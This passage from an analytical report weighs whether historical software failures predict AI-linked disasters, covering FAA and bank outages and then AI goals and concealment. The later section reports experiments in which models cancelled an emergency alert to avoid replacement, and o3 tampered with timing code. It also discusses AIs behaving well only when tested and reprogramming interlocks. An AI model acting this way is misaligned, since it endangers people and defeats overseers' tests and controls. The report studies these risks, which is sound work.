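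Halldale's summary says the FAA also blamed its old network, "not its modernization efforts". This is only partly right, because the flood that the old equipment could not cope with began when technicians were upgrading that equipment. The failed attempt on 21 October was a warning that something was wrong at the site. As in most of the historical failures, the accident followed new conditions and an unheeded warning.

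About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and all landed safely. Controllers still had some radio and radar, and they could stop more aircraft from joining the traffic. The financial loss was probably below the $1 billion threshold for a serious disaster. Operators cancelled about 12,500 flights that day, not all because of the ground stop, so the loss would have to average about $80,000 per cancelled flight to reach $1 billion. A failure lasting several days might have passed the threshold without hurting anyone.

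### The argument about rushed patches

The claim that AI was behind the outages rests mainly on those at Bank of America, Wells Fargo, JPMorgan Chase and the US National Security Agency (NSA). Bank customers had trouble using their accounts, and the NSA lost an internal network for classified information. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes for AI-found flaws*, relays a Washington Sun report that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that hurried security patches were the cause. AI models had found large numbers of flaws, and organisations were rushing to fix them before attackers with similar models could exploit them.

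The report relied on three unnamed people. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) says a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, also linked badly installed patches to the NSA and bank outages. Warner's office is a named source, but his staff may have heard the claim in the same private talks, so this is not necessarily independent confirmation.

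Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) rated two of the report's claims unproven and one misleading, because explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted them. Administration officials said the outages were unconnected. The headline of Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026) goes well beyond the evidence, because even the unnamed sources blamed patches that people had installed too quickly, rather than an AI breaking something.

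The general mechanism is nevertheless plausible. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Suppose each fix has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an outage at a particular bank. The chance of at least one outage a month then rises from

1 − 0.9999¹⁷⁰ ≈ 1.7 per cent

to

1 − 0.9999¹⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 13 per cent.

The failure rate is invented, and the real risks are not independent because companies install fixes in bundles. But if testing time per fix also falls, the risk will grow faster than the number of fixes. Bank of America has assigned 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors to the work, which gives some idea of the pressure.

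Specialists quoted by Forlini disagree about what this means. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, calls it a failure of implementation, because the AI finds a flaw in seconds but may not identify what else the fix will break. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance thinks the disruption is a necessary stage and expects it to ease as companies repair their older code. He compares it to closing a cracked bridge, which is inconvenient but better than a collapse. Both could be right, since the patches may be necessary and the testing inadequate. Steinhauer's view implies a few dangerous years, while Shah's implies that the danger will last until companies test changes as fast as AI proposes them.

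The roles of Microsoft's defect and the FAA's router are reasonably well established, and AI has not been shown to have played a part in either. The role of AI-found flaws in the outages at the banks and the NSA remains unproven. Even if investigators confirm it, those outages would count as AI-linked under this report's definition only if AI had also written or installed the patches. The count can therefore exclude an accident that AI did much to cause. AI may make conventional software riskier, and a forecast that multiplies a fixed base rate by AI's share of software will miss that increase.

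### Goals and concealment

A critic could accept everything so far and still reject the comparison with older accidents. The Therac-25's counter had no aims and returned to zero regardless of whether a patient was on the table or an engineer was watching. A capable AI might pursue a goal its makers did not intend, behave well during tests, and hide what it is doing. Counting software failures since 1985 cannot show how often AI will behave this way, because no earlier software could.

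Experiments support this objection. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 leading models in simulated companies. In one scenario, an executive who planned to replace the AI was trapped in a dangerously hot server room with too little oxygen, and the AI could cancel the automatic call for help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs. The researchers had deliberately built an extreme situation with few other options, and they knew of no comparable case in real use. Even so, a model switched off an alarm because that served its goal, whereas FirstEnergy lost its alarms by accident.

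METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found a milder version in June 2025. It asked OpenAI's model o3 to make programs run faster, and in some attempts the model tampered with the code that timed them. Software that does this undermines testing in a way that a race condition cannot. A million successful tests are normally evidence that the next run will succeed too, but if a system can recognise a test, they may show only that it behaves well when tested.

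Independent interlocks are a better defence. A float switch wired to the valve's power supply works equally well against a typing error, a confused model and a deceptive one. But it fails if the AI can reprogram it or persuade an engineer to disconnect it, so defences against a deceptive AI need to be beyond its influence as well as separate from it.

The objection is right about the largest possible losses, but it has less effect on which disaster is likely to come first. Suppose ordinary accidents give a 14 per cent chance of a serious AI-linked disaster in five years, with 300 deaths if it happens. The expected number of deaths is

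0.14 × 300 = 42.

Adding a 0.1 per cent chance that an AI deliberately causes a million deaths barely changes the chance of a serious disaster, but it raises the expected number of deaths by 1,000, to about 25 times the original figure. These numbers are only illustrations, and the 0.1 per cent could be far too low. Samotsvety's forecasters gave about a 10 per cent chance, over a longer period, of AI killing more than a million people. An estimate of the average loss from AI based on past accidents will probably be much too low, but those accidents can still be a fair guide to how the first serious AI accident begins.

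The reference class is still a good match for conventional programs that AI writes or changes, as long as people specify what the programs should do and test them before use. It also covers trained controllers with a narrow task, such as steering one car or setting one valve, and failures in which operators lose the information they need. The match is weaker for a single model that runs thousands of machines, because older software rarely made so many decisions in so many places at once. The class does not cover an AI agent that can act across many systems, conceal its actions and work around the people trying to stop it.
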